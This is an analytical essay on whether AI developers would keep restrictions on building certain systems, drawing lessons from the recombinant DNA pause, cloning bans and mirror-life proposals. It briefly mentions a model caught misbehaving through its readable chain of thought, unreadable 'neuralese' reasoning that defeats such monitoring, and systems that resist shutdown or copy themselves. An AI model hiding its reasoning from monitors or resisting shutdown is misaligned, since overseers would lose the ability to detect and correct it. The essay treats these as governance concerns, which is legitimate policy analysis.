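# Can developers be held to restrictions on building particular kinds of AI systems?

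## What a restriction on research is, and how to tell whether it holds

Would AI developers keep a promise, or obey a government order, not to build a certain kind of system? This became a practical question in 2026. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among them), have begun to propose limits on their own work, and campaigners want much stricter ones. AI has little history by which to judge such proposals, but biology has fifty years of it. In 1974 a group of American researchers asked their colleagues to stop certain gene-splicing experiments until safety rules existed, and they mostly did. But the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972 and then ran a secret weapons programme for two decades.

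Some conclude from this that researchers can hold back when the danger is clear enough. Others expect any restriction to fail once the forbidden work becomes profitable. Still others would let developers build what they like and hold them responsible for what their systems do. They disagree partly because they count different things as a restriction and as success.

### The forms a restriction takes

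Here, a restriction is any voluntary or legal rule or promise not to pursue a specified line of research or build a specified kind of system. Restrictions differ mainly in whom they bind and in the consequences of a breach.

A voluntary pause carries the lightest penalty for breaking it. Researchers agree among themselves to stop, and anyone who carries on risks only their reputation. In January 2012, influenza researchers suspended experiments on how bird flu might spread between mammals. They planned a 60-day pause, but it lasted about a year. The best-known proposal for a similar pause in AI never took effect. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, circulated a letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month halt to AI training, and Silicon Valley ignored it, as Semafor noted in *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). A professional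 norm has no end date, and colleagues, journals and employers enforce it by shunning people who break it. Many biologists hold to a norm against starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, even where the law doesn't address it. The nearest equivalent in AI is a widespread view that models' reasoning should stay readable.

A funding condition restricts only work done with the funder's money. From 2014 to 2017 the US government withheld funds from some gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties), but it did not ban privately funded work. Frontier developers get their money from investors and customers, so a condition on public research grants would barely affect them.

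A licensing requirement forbids work by default until a regulator approves it. British scientists need a licence to experiment on human embryos. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), head of the Future of Life Institute, asked every country for a similar rule in AI, under which companies would have to guarantee that a system is safe and controllable before they develop it and again before they release it. A criminal ban goes further because no permit is available. In 2001, Britain made it a crime to place a cloned human embryo in a woman's womb. Aguirre also wants AI executives to be criminally liable, but for causing significant harm rather than for building a forbidden system.

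Finally, a treaty binds governments, each of which must then control the laboratories in its own territory. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has 189 parties and no inspectors. No comparable treaty covers frontier AI. Aguirre recounts that in September 2026 Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, and that President Trump rejected the idea of governing it internationally the next day.

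### Rules about designs and rules about results

A restriction must specify what it forbids. A design restriction forbids building something in a certain way, regardless of what it turns out to do. A result restriction forbids making or using anything that has, or lacks, a tested property, regardless of how it was built.

Bans on heritable genome editing are design restrictions. Such editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that descendants inherit. A doctor who edits an embryo and starts a pregnancy breaks the rule even if the child is healthy. The 2014 US funding pause was closer to a result restriction. It covered experiments that officials expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals, largely regardless of technique.

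In AI, a rule against models that reason in a form people cannot read restricts design. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, was an early proposal for a rule based on capabilities, under which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause whenever a model failed. The wording of a rule can blur the difference. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a campaign page from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, includes the text of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which unions, religious groups and AI campaigners endorsed. One clause, headed "No Reckless Architectures", prohibits systems designed so that they can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. The heading suggests a rule about design, but an inspector would probably have to enforce the clause by testing what the finished system can do.

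### Compliance, erosion and evasion

People comply with a restriction on research when they could do the forbidden work and have reason to do it, but do not. A botanist with no virus laboratory does not count as complying with a ban on virus experiments.

A restriction erodes when whoever controls it openly narrows, reinterprets or drops it, so that work once forbidden becomes allowed. In evasion, the rule stays in place, but people do the forbidden work in secret or move it to a place, funder or method that the rule does not cover. The Soviet weapons programme was evasion by secrecy, but evasion can also be public and lawful. In 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal money for research on embryonic stem cells, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion in state bonds for stem cell research.

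A restriction can end without having eroded. A moratorium is a restriction meant to last until a set date or until some condition holds. If its makers lift it when the condition holds, they have kept their promise. But people often leave the condition vague, and then almost any ending can pass for the planned one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, discusses a possible agreement between states and argues that it remains unclear which conditions should decide when they relax the limits.

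### Why a clean record can prove little

Biologists may leave forbidden work undone for reasons unrelated to the rule, because they don't know how to do it or see nothing to gain from it. The share of biology's restrictions that nobody has broken is therefore misleading as a success rate. For example, nobody can yet build a living bacterium out of mirror-image molecules, so the absence of such bacteria is not yet evidence that biologists would keep to a ban on them.

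An example with invented numbers shows how large the problem is. Let *q* be the chance that somebody both can and wants to do the forbidden work, *b* the chance that such a person ignores the restriction, and *d* the chance that outsiders find out. The chance that outsiders see no breach is then 1 − *qbd*. If everybody with the means and the motive ignores a restriction, it is worthless and *b* = 1. But if the work is difficult and unrewarding (*q* = 0.1) and outsiders detect only half of breaches (*d* = 0.5), they will still see no breach 95% of the time. With a restriction that everybody respects, they would see no breach 100% of the time, so a clean record is only weak evidence that people respect the restriction. If *q* and *d* were both 0.9, outsiders would see no breach of the worthless restriction only 19% of the time, and a clean record would be real evidence.

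So there are three things to ask of any case before counting it.

- Was the work feasible? This means feasible at the time, for the people under the restriction, and not merely possible in principle.
- Did anyone want it? Money, prestige and military advantage all count as reasons, and an easier route to the same end counts against.
- Would a breach have been seen? Russia's president admitted to the Soviet weapons programme only in 1992, so for two decades the treaty's public record was cleaner than the facts.

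A restriction can partly succeed even if it is eventually broken. If one laboratory breaks it and a hundred comply, it has still prevented a great deal of work, and if it delays an experiment by five years, it may have achieved the delay its drafters wanted. How much this partial success matters depends on the danger. If harm grows with the amount of forbidden work, cutting that work by nine-tenths is a large success, but if a single pathogen or AI system could cause a catastrophe, the same reduction may not be nearly enough.

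### How current AI models work

Judging whether a forbidden AI design is feasible, or whether anyone wants it, requires knowing roughly how developers make these systems. A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, which developers set in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this as training a predictor or, equivalently, a compressor. He thinks developers' other methods mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

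The later stage relies heavily on reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a piece of software, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's own figures as showing that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stage, and that pretraining has since begun to improve again. Because progress can come from either stage, a restriction on only one would leave developers another way forward.

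A model's architecture is the plan of its computation, which sets how many layers of calculation there are and what feeds into what. Engineers choose it before training. In the usual architecture, text goes in, passes through the layers as long lists of numbers, and comes out as one more fragment of text. Researchers call the number of steps in this pass its depth, and depth limits how far a model can get with a problem in one pass. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares the way round this limit to jotting down one's working in a hard sum. The model writes out an intermediate result, takes that text in again as input, and continues from there. The running text is called its chain of thought.

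Later passes can also draw on some of the internal numbers from earlier ones. But in this architecture, a line of reasoning longer than a single pass has to go through words, which people can read. Hashim reports that OpenAI caught a model misbehaving during training by reading its chain of thought. This text is one of the few ways developers can see what happens inside a model, but it is an incomplete record, so a chain of thought with no sign of misbehaviour does not prove that the model behaved well.

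Opaque recurrence lets a model reason without writing anything down. Engineers feed the model's internal numbers back into it so that it can run through further steps of reasoning. This is attractive because the internal state can carry much more information than text. A text fragment chosen from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries fewer than 18 bits, while the internal state at each step consists of thousands of numbers. For the same reason, nobody can simply read it. Researchers nickname the extreme form "neuralese". OpenAI's Astra model reportedly uses a milder form, and people dispute how much this matters. One way to place a model on this scale is to measure its opaque serial depth, which is the longest run of consecutive computing steps it can take without passing through readable text.

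### Four proposals

Four proposed restrictions on AI had serious backers by the end of 2026.

1. Developers would not build models with opaque recurrence; according to Hashim, some safety researchers think no company should take even a small step that weakens readable reasoning.
2. Developers would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems and people contribute less and less, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants such speed limits written into law.
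3. Developers would agree on a shared capability ceiling, which Pachocki would base partly on log-perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining.
4. Governments would prohibit superintelligence, at least until scientists agree that developers can build it safely and the public accepts it.

Only the first is plainly a design restriction. The ceiling and the prohibition concern what a system can do, and the speed limit concerns how developers use a model they already have. Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, has started only on the speed limit. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the company's promise that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström thinks 14 days is absurdly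 short. Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The promise also covers only the new model, so the company can keep using the previous one for the same research during those 14 days.

The shared ceiling has no agreed number yet. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki proposes that developers commit to staying below a first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to reading chains of thought. This is a conditional moratorium. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he hopes the field can agree on common limits.

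The prohibition has by far the most public support. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but merely a demand for adequate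 safety measures. In the terms used here it is a moratorium with loose conditions, since the statement contains no test for consensus or buy-in.

More than 50,000 people had signed the statement by the time the AI Safety Newsletter covered it, and the Future of Life Institute counted 134,015 signatures by mid-2026. The Pro-Human AI Declaration repeated the demand in March 2026, as did Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that September. The companies that would have to stop are not persuaded. Amodei, who wants a slower pace, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop the technology first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American developers and officials have the same fear about China, and that roughly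 40% of the stock market is tied to AI.

The motive to build superintelligence is therefore strong, but no developer has yet built a system that meets the definition. A prohibition enacted tomorrow could go unbroken for some time simply because nobody was able to break it. Engineers can already build opaque recurrence, however, and it may make models more capable for the same money, so developers who promised to avoid it would have both the ability and a motive to break that promise from the first day.

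## The view that restraint can hold: recombinant DNA, human cloning and mirror life

Some people expect that AI developers could keep such a promise, because scientists have given up tempting work before. Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argues this in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), disputing the belief that people will sooner or later build any technology worth having. She lists valuable technologies that she guesses have advanced much more slowly than they could have because people worried about safety or ethics. The list includes nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning and a vaccine against group A streptococcus. American regulators banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year.

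Grace also thinks economic pressure is weaker than it looks. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, while bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This suggests that people can fail to pursue a large reward for a long time, and that a fairly small obstacle might delay a technology by years. It isn't evidence of restraint, because nobody was holding penicillin back.

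Treaties play only a small part in her account. People mostly refrain from things because they see the harm to themselves or because others would think badly of them, and countries with little in common often arrive at similar rules without negotiating. Her example is the genetic modification of people. She thinks it would make a country more competitive, yet hardly any country pursues it.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to profit from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. The list is long, but the group's page *Incentivized technologies not pursued* shows only three cases that its researchers have investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, cooling the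 planet artificially could be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, yet climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented the research. The group attributes much of this restraint to social norms, especially where regulators back them. For example, a drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators might not survive the damage to its reputation.

But it's unclear who was really tempted to try geoengineering, since most of the benefit of a cooler planet would go to people who hadn't paid for it. AI Impacts treats this as the main reason to doubt its own cases. Norms in a small field can also weaken quickly. When the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold in two years. Biology is a better test because identifiable people there gave up experiments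 they were equipped to do.

### The recombinant DNA pause

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have spliced together from different organisms. Around 1970 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to splice a monkey virus called SV40, which causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. His student Janet Mertz described the plan on a summer course in June 1971, and Robert Pollack, an instructor on the course, telephoned Berg to object. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), Pollack feared that tumour genes might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't show that the work was safe, and he put it aside.

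Others were less cautious, and plenty of them wanted to do this work. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer spliced a gene for antibiotic resistance into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and pass around, and the gene worked inside *E. coli*. Scientists elsewhere began asking for plasmids. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Berg was "really shocked" to find that some of them were planning the tumour-virus experiment he had given up.

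In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, Cohen and Boyer among them, published a letter in the journal *Science*. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

- Type 1 was the construction of plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, where those strains didn't already have it. It included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics.
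- Type 2 was the splicing of DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses into plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

They asked colleagues only to think carefully before starting a wider class of work, splicing ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. They admitted that the dangers were only possible, that they had few data, and that worthwhile experiments would suffer. The deferral was to last until people had tried to evaluate the hazards and "some resolution of the outstanding questions has been achieved". That condition was vague, but the letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, which gave everyone a date to wait for.

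Many scientists protested and then complied. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, written in 1997 for an American commission considering human cloning, Cook-Deegan also knew of no violation. Both judgements concern open research. Soviet weapons scientists were secretly taking up gene splicing during the same period, and outsiders could not have counted their experiments.

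The promised meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 scientists attended, along with some lawyers and 16 reporters. The scientists agreed, though not unanimously, to end the pause and resume work under safeguards. Some experiments stayed off limits, including work with known carcinogens and toxin-producing genes, according to Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*. The day the meeting ended, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, adopted the conference's draft statement as interim rules for federally funded work.

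The full NIH guidelines followed in June 1976. They graded experiments on two scales, physical and biological. The physical scale ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, through P3, which required negative air pressure throughout the laboratory, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving. On the biological scale, EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which rarely settles in the human bowel. EK2 meant a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required researchers to check this by feeding the bacteria to animals. Biologists could therefore often go ahead with a risky experiment if they used a secure enough laboratory and a weak enough strain.

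### Breaches, and why there were so few

The first known breach came within a year. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) were racing several rivals to clone the rat gene for insulin, which means getting bacteria to copy it. They wanted to use pBR322, a superior plasmid built at UCSF. The NIH committee provisionally approved it in January 1977, but the guidelines also required the NIH director to certify it. Axel Ullrich, a researcher who had been in America for six months, heard about the approval by telephone and started work before the director had certified the plasmid. His colleague Peter Seeburg used the same plasmid for the growth hormone gene.

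By 4 February Ullrich knew that the plasmid wasn't certified. He destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after his department chairman spoke to the NIH's deputy director. He then repeated the work with a certified but technically inferior plasmid. In May the laboratory's directors announced the cloned gene to the press without mentioning the first attempt. A reporter for *Science* revealed that attempt on 30 September.

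The breach took place in a well-known laboratory, yet it stayed out of public view for most of a year. Cook-Deegan regards it as inadvertent at first, and points out that pBR322 turned out to be safer than the plasmids already in use. The six weeks after 4 February are harder to excuse. The drug company Eli Lilly later argued in a patent case that the researchers had knowingly used an uncertified plasmid, and the judge relied on facts that the university's and the NIH's investigators had missed.

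A dispute at Harvard is better evidence for restraint. Charles Thomas said openly that he thought the dangers of recombinant DNA were imaginary. When an environmental group found that the NIH had no formal agreement with him on file, the agency held up his grants for this research for five months while investigators interviewed his staff. None of them said he had ever broken the guidelines. Thomas followed the guidelines even though he rejected the reasons for them and had the skill and motive to ignore them.

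Cook-Deegan records only one deliberate breach, and it happened abroad. In July 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, while his university's ethics board was still considering his proposal. The board rejected it the day after he finished. Rumours spread among other specialists, and the *Los Angeles Times* broke the story in October. American rules applied to Cline even abroad, because they covered any molecule made with federal research money and any work on human subjects by staff of his university. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants.

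Funding explains much of why more researchers didn't do what Cline did. The NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA research, so it could punish a laboratory by withholding support. Also, few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders mostly knew one another. The complete pause lasted only seven months, and afterwards researchers had a permitted way to do most of the work they wanted to do.

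Biologists also faced a worse prospect, regulation by law. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports at least twelve bills in Congress between 1976 and 1979 to regulate the field. None passed, but a scandal might have led Congress to pass one.

Private companies matter most for a comparison with AI, but there were few of them, and accounts differ on whether they had to follow the guidelines. The National Library of Medicine says federal agencies compelled them to, whereas Cook-Deegan says they did so voluntarily. Cook-Deegan doubts that scientists would have put up with heavier rules for long, given the prizes on offer. He writes that it was one thing for racing drivers to hold position for a few laps under a caution flag, but "quite another to put a permanent governor on the engine".

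The NIH soon loosened its guidelines for recombinant DNA research. It revised them in 1978, and from January 1979 it required less containment for work with *E. coli*, because none of these experiments had done any harm. It also handed enforcement to the researchers' own institutions. These changes eroded the restrictions, but the guidelines had included a procedure for amendment from the start, and the evidence had changed. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) concludes from the history of the guidelines that scientists can regulate themselves, despite later problems with dangerous pathogens.

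This conclusion is open to doubt because the evidence of safety and the prospect of profit arrived together. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and researchers cloned the insulin and growth hormone genes soon afterwards. If the danger had proved real, biologists would have had to choose between strict rules and a new industry. They never faced that choice, so we can't tell from the record which they would have preferred.

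### Human cloning

Restraint has a better record with reproductive cloning than with recombinant DNA, at least in the formal rules. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced Dolly, a sheep cloned by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed. Within days President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private laboratories to hold off too. The Council of Europe opened a protocol against human cloning for signature in 1998, and Britain made such cloning a crime in 2001. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly called on governments to prohibit human cloning, in a non-binding declaration that passed by 84 votes to 34. The United States has relied on state laws and funding limits because Congress could not agree on a national ban.

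No one has confirmed the birth of a cloned person, though several people have claimed success. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the Raelian religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve and promised DNA tests, which it never produced. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, also claimed to have started cloned pregnancies or to be attempting them, but no baby ever appeared. If they were telling the truth about their intentions, the bans and their colleagues' disapproval didn't stop them from trying, and they probably failed because they didn't know how to clone a person.

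Cloning was very difficult. The Scottish team made 277 reconstructed eggs to get Dolly, and nobody derived stem cells from a cloned human embryo until 2013. In 2018 scientists in Shanghai reported the first monkeys cloned by the same method. Using cells from a fetus, they had put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy animals. When they used cells from an adult, which is what most people would mean by cloning a person, the two monkeys born both died soon after. Anyone trying to clone a person would have had to expect many miscarriages and perhaps dead or disabled children.

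There was also little to gain from cloning people. Cook-Deegan could think of no urgent medical reason to do it and suspected that a moratorium might mainly serve to "thwart an egocentric billionaire". He warned that withholding federal funds would not achieve this, since a similar limit had left research on test-tube fertilisation to private clinics. Infertile couples can use that treatment and donated eggs or sperm, and few would prefer a dangerous experiment.

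So for most of the period since 1997, the absence of a cloned baby is weak evidence of how well people keep to bans. It has been slightly stronger evidence since 2018, because competent laboratories now have a method that works in monkeys and have apparently not tried it on people. A defender of restraint can add that the difficulty of cloning depends partly on the bans, because techniques improve with practice and few scientists practise something that would end their careers. AI Impacts similarly argues that opposition to nuclear reactors slowed builders in gaining the experience that might have made reactors cheaper. If the same is true of cloning, the bans have helped keep it difficult, though no one knows by how much.

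### Mirror life

Scientists have tried to stop work on mirror life at a much earlier stage. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life uses only one form of each. Proteins contain left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Chemists already make individual mirror-image molecules, which interest drug developers because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror cell might manufacture them cheaply.

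In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. If it could live on nutrients that have no handedness, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists recommended that nobody try to build mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for such work, unless compelling evidence showed it to be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell herself and gave it up, much as Berg had given up his tumour virus experiment.

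The proposal went to a wider audience in February 2025, when about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the first conference. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* reports that participants discussed whether to ban mirror life or make sure it is used responsibly, and who should decide. They did not reach a single answer, and Bossu (2025), in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*, notes that the meeting produced no joint statement. The organisers instead collected separate appeals, which covered mirror life among other risks, according to MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt and the Spirit of Asilomar*. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that an appeal needed support from only 10% of attendees.

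Later that year a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where to set the limits. This amounts to a professional norm, which funders can back by refusing grants, but the committee's recommendation does not bind laboratories.

The disagreement is mostly about how far the restriction should reach. Few people defend building a mirror bacterium, but some want to stop at an earlier step, such as a mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that would let a cell (or a chemist) make mirror proteins in quantity. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist whose laboratory builds mirror-image enzymes, objects that worries about an organism that is still far off shouldn't block useful research on molecules. A rule against only the finished bacterium would allow his work, but it would also let others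 come steadily closer to building one. Banning the ribosome too would be safer but would hold back some medical research now.

"Confronting risks of mirror life" (2024) estimated that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so the main restriction, on creating them, is still untested. Optimists are impressed by how early it came. Few careers and no large company depend on mirror cells, so researchers can give them up with little loss, and AI Impacts thinks scientific communities have most influence over a technology at this stage. It doubts that a taboo would work as well on AI, because many people have already invested their careers in it.

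### Who set the terms at Asilomar

Ben Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, who study the relation between science and democracy, think Asilomar is a poor model even if everyone did comply. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) sets out the criticism that the people who stood to gain from gene splicing decided which of its risks deserved attention, and the public was expected to accept their answer. Hurlbut would rather society worked out together what it wants from a technology. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted in GMWatch (2025), complains that Asilomar's participants left out the genetic alteration of people and the possible abuse of the research, and so dealt with "the means, not the ends".

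Some insiders came to share these doubts. At a follow-up meeting in 2000, which many of the original organisers attended, participants agreed that the format was outdated, partly because commercial interests now compromised the scientists' independence. Blue and Hogan see the same problem in AI. They think the Future of Life Institute's invitation-only conference at Asilomar in 2017, which produced 23 voluntary principles, helped industry keep control of the rules.

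A restriction can be undemocratic and still hold, so this doesn't refute the claim that scientists kept their word. But it suggests a less flattering reason why they did: biologists had largely written the rules themselves, had chosen which hazards to cover, and could still pursue most of their ambitions. Harvard International Review adds that many were relieved to have headed off legislation. AI companies might well keep restrictions they write for themselves in the same way, but those restrictions could be nearly worthless. Häggström made this kind of complaint about Anthropic's 14-day promise.

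Berg answered that the conference succeeded because it stuck to plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. Cook-Deegan's history of fetal research gives this some support. The quarrel there was moral, no experiment could settle it, and Congress fought over it for more than two decades without resolving it. The Asilomar meeting of 2025 was more diverse and produced separate appeals, which also suggests that a wider debate makes agreement harder.

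The public got a say in the 1970s, but only after scientists had framed the question. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on recombinant DNA research and lifted it early in 1977 after a bitter debate. Michael John Gorman, director of the MIT Museum, recommends that debate as a blueprint for governing AI (MIT, *Michael John Gorman Publishes Op-Ed in the Observer*, 2026). In 1978 the health secretary had the NIH committee expanded to include more lay members. Donald Fredrickson, then director of the NIH, had misgivings but later changed his mind because the new members eased the political conflict. Public involvement does not seem to have made biologists less willing to comply.

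### Whether more money changes the answer

The comparison with AI is weakest on financial incentives. Most of the biologists of 1974 worked in universities on public grants, while most AI developers work for private companies that answer to investors. AI Impacts expects the value of AI to be easier for companies to capture than the value of nuclear power or geoengineering was. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause and started an AI company the same year.

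AI today is closer to the biology of 1974 than current biology is, in that few groups can do the work. Central Florida Public Media's *50 years after a seminal conference big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) reports that tools for altering genes have become so cheap and widespread that a repeat of Asilomar is hard to imagine. Training a frontier model still takes enormous resources, which only a handful of companies have. But no funder has the power over these companies that the NIH had over Berg's colleagues.

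Grace replies that the size of the prize matters less than people think if winning it may kill the winner. She models this as a game in which two players each have ten units of wealth and building advanced AI costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has, and if both build, neither gains. But if either player builds, the AI may destroy everything, and each player then loses ten units. The table shows the better choice in each case, followed by its expected payoff and then the expected payoff of the other choice.

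| Chance that building destroys everything | If the rival holds back | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Build (9 against 0) | Build (−1 against −10) |
| 50% | Hold back (0 against −1) | Build (−6 against −10) |
| 100% | Hold back (0 against −11) | Hold back (−10 against −11) |

Only the top row shows a true arms race, in which building is best whatever the rival does. In the middle row, each player does best by copying the other, so both could hold back if each trusted the other to do so. With these payoffs, the arms race ends when the chance of disaster passes 45%, and above 90% neither player should build.

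Grace made the numbers up, and she notes that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI. If the loss is 100 units, a player whose rival holds back should also hold back once the risk exceeds about 8%. But if the rival is building, the threshold stays at 90%, because in this game a second builder doesn't increase the risk. A larger loss therefore makes a mutual promise more attractive but doesn't give either player a reason to stop alone.

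Companies and governments that believe they are in the top row may also be overrating the prize. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, and argues that such a short-lived lead isn't worth a permanent loss of safety. This is a fair argument against governments scrapping rules to get ahead, but the same figures suggest that rivals could soon overtake a company that paused.

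Grace has a second model in which holding back alone can make sense. The players divide their effort between safety and speed, and half of one player's safety work also benefits the other. In her example, an unsafe system has a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival does no safety work. The other player's best strategy is then to put all its effort into safety. This leaves it no chance of finishing first, but it brings the likely winner halfway to a safe system. The result depends on the rival using the safety work it receives.

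## The view that restrictions give way when the forbidden work pays: gene-edited babies and the AI race

In Grace's last model, a careful company has some reason to hold back alone. The opposing view is that a company that holds back only hands the work to someone less careful, and that restrictions last only until the forbidden work becomes feasible, valuable and open to a rival.

Amodei applied this view to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, calling the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power, so if one company declined to build it, others would do so nearly as fast. He also argued that if every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian states would carry on. He saw no way to persuade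 them to stop, given the value of AI and the lack of "any meaningful enforcement mechanism".

Amodei estimated that trillions of dollars a year were at stake, and blamed that money for the failure of even mild proposals in Washington. But he saw a path to a "slight moderation". Democratic countries would deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, which might slow it down for a few years. They could then use that lead to build AI more carefully, while their companies competed under common rules. So Amodei thought restrictions could bind rivals under the same legal system, but probably not others.

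Amodei's argument is in some tension with his claim that chips and chip-making tools are the greatest single bottleneck to powerful AI. If he is right about the bottleneck, the method is simple but the hardware is scarce, and governments that control the hardware have at least part of the enforcement mechanism he says is missing. His claim about authoritarian states was also a forecast, since the United States had not offered China a mutual slowdown and been refused.

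Anthropic made a more specific case against pausing alone that June. Its *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025, and warned that AI might eventually design and train its own successors. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. But it did not offer to go first, because a meaningful pause would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries", as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Unless something made the slowdown credible, less cautious developers could use it to catch up or pull ahead, according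 to heise online's *Skynet scenario*.

This is a serious argument, but it assumes that the company considering a pause is more careful than the rivals behind it, and every developer can believe that about itself. The size of the lead also matters, because a company six months ahead can pause for two months and still be in front.

### Gene-edited babies

The best evidence from biology for the pessimists is heritable genome editing, which a scientist carried out after almost everyone in the field had agreed not to.

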